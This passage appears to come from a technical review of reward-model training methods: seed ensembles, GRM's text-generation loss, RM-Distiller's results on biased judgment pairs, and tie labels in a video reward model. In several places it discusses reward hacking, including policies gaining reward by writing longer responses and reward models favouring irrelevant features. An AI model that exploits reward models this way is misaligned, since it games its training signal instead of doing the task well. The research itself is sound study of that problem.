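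Zhang and colleagues built their ensembles from three models trained on the same data with different random seeds, which makes shared errors likely. On RewardBench, these ensembles beat a single plain model by 0.3 to 2.8 points, a smaller gain than SMORM's. They report no PPO or best-of-n results for the ensembles, so those tests can't show whether three reward models resist hacking better than one trained with attribute ratings. Li and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that ensembles reduce hacking but don't eliminate it.

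### Why text generation helped in one study and not another

GRM's text-generation loss is meant to preserve the backbone's general knowledge of language, so that the reward model handles unfamiliar responses better. GRM did worse than the plain model in Zhang and colleagues' reruns, but a similar loss improved accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' RM-Distiller.

The text was different, to begin with. RM-Distiller's student learned to reproduce a stronger teacher's answers, while GRM has no such teacher.

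The weights also mean different things in the two methods. Zhang and colleagues gave the text loss a weight of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 beside the Bradley-Terry loss. With GPT-4o as the teacher, RM-Distiller's best weights were 0.2 for the text loss and 0.8 for the squared error of the reward gap, a ratio of 0.25. But squared error has a much larger gradient with respect to the reward gap. When the gap is 0 and the target is 3, its derivative is −6, compared with −0.5 for Bradley-Terry, so a text weight of 0.25 beside squared error has about as much relative influence as 0.02 beside Bradley-Terry.

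Weights of 1 and 10 therefore gave text generation far more influence than it had in RM-Distiller, where raising the text weight from 0.2 to 0.3 eliminated the gain. The poor results at 1 and 10 are unsurprising. The poor result at 0.01, GRM's usual setting, is harder to explain and may come from the rerun itself. A small text loss seems useful, but GRM's in-distribution PPO result shows that it doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking.

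### RM-Distiller on deliberately misleading pairs

EvalBiasBench contains pairs in which the worse response has a feature that often misleads judges. Zhou and colleagues compared the full RM-Distiller method with training on the teacher's winners alone. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct pairs:

| Bias | Pairs | GPT-4o as teacher, winners only | GPT-4o, full method | Qwen3-14B as teacher, winners only | Qwen3-14B, full method |
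|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Concreteness | 14 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Empty reference | 13 | 1 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Content continuation | 12 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Nested instruction | 12 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Familiar knowledge | 12 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| All | 80 | 24 (30.0%) | 46 (57.5%) | 38 (47.5%) | 51 (63.8%) |

"Empty reference" means that the prompt refers to text that isn't there, and "content continuation" means that the worse response continues the user's text instead of following the instruction. Both overall gains are substantial, but the individual categories are small and their results are inconsistent. Familiar knowledge, for example, improved by six pairs with one teacher and got worse by three with the other.

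Length remained a serious weakness. The two full models ranked 3 and 5 of the 17 length pairs correctly, well below the 8 or 9 expected from guessing. A policy trained on either reward model could probably still raise its score by writing longer responses.

RM-Bench's hard comparisons give some idea of how much teacher scores, edited pairs and text generation each help a model resist such biases. Using score differences raised accuracy on these comparisons by about 5 points with either teacher. With GPT-4o, adding edited pairs then raised accuracy from 19.0% to 34.6%, and adding text generation lowered it to 32.2%. Training on near-identical pairs may therefore reduce reliance on stylistic shortcuts more than finer scores do.

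Zhou and colleagues also trained policies on the GPT-4o students. The full method's policies had higher win rates on AlpacaEval, and on FollowBench, a test of detailed instructions, they satisfied all the constraints in a prompt about 1.5 percentage points more often. This held for all six combinations of training prompts and algorithms.

However, reinforcement learning made the policies' AlpacaEval responses about 2.2 times as long, whether the reward came from the full method or from winners alone. The full method produced somewhat better policies but didn't limit this growth in response length. Like SMORM's policies, these were trained without a KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues didn't track a gold reward during training, so their results can't show whether quality peaked and then fell.

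### Tie labels in a video reward model

A reward model can become more useful for training without becoming noticeably more accurate. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for generated videos. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail for qualities such as realistic bodies and movement. The researchers then paired passing videos with failing ones, even when the prompts differed, and trained the model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

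They then added pairs of passing videos as ties, each with a soft label of 0.5, so that the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal. Without these ties, Bradley-Terry training on passes and fails never compares two passing videos, so it can give one of them a much higher reward because of some irrelevant feature.

| Training pairs | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity of trained policy | Motion quality of trained policy |
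|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 77.63% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Wins and ties between passing videos | 78.27% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Wins and all ties | 77.78% | 0.870 | 0.069 |

Before this training, the video generator scored 0.843 for human fidelity, an automated measure of whether people look realistic and consistent, and −0.098 for motion quality. Adding ties between passing videos roughly doubled the improvement in human fidelity, although it changed the reward model's accuracy by less than a point. Lian and colleagues saw a similar gain with a different output layer.

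Suppose, for example, that a group contains three good videos and one bad one, and a reward model trained without ties gives them 8, 4, 4 and 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which turns these rewards into about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then reinforces only the first video, including whatever irrelevant feature earned it an 8. If ties change the rewards to 4.2, 4, 4 and 0, the rescaled values are about +0.7, +0.5, +0.5 and −1.7, so training reinforces all three good videos. Both sets of rewards rank every good video above the bad one, so accuracy on pass-fail pairs is the same.

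The tie pairs also gave the model more training examples, so regularisation may not explain the whole gain. But more pairs aren't enough by themselves. The version with all ties used another 150,000 pairs of failing videos and a different loss that models ties explicitly, and its policy did no better on human fidelity than the one trained without ties. Lian and colleagues argue that two failing videos can be bad to very different degrees, so calling them tied teaches the model something false. Two passing videos can differ in quality too, and the researchers recommend ties between passing videos only for qualities where a pass means the videos are practically equal.

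Another of their experiments had the opposite result. Adding a pass-or-fail classification loss barely changed accuracy (78.3%, compared with 78.5% without it), but the trained policy's motion quality fell from 0.330 to 0.115. The researchers blame smaller reward gaps between good and bad videos. The relative spacing of the rewards must also have changed harmfully, because GRPO's rescaling would cancel the effect of shrinking every gap by the same factor.
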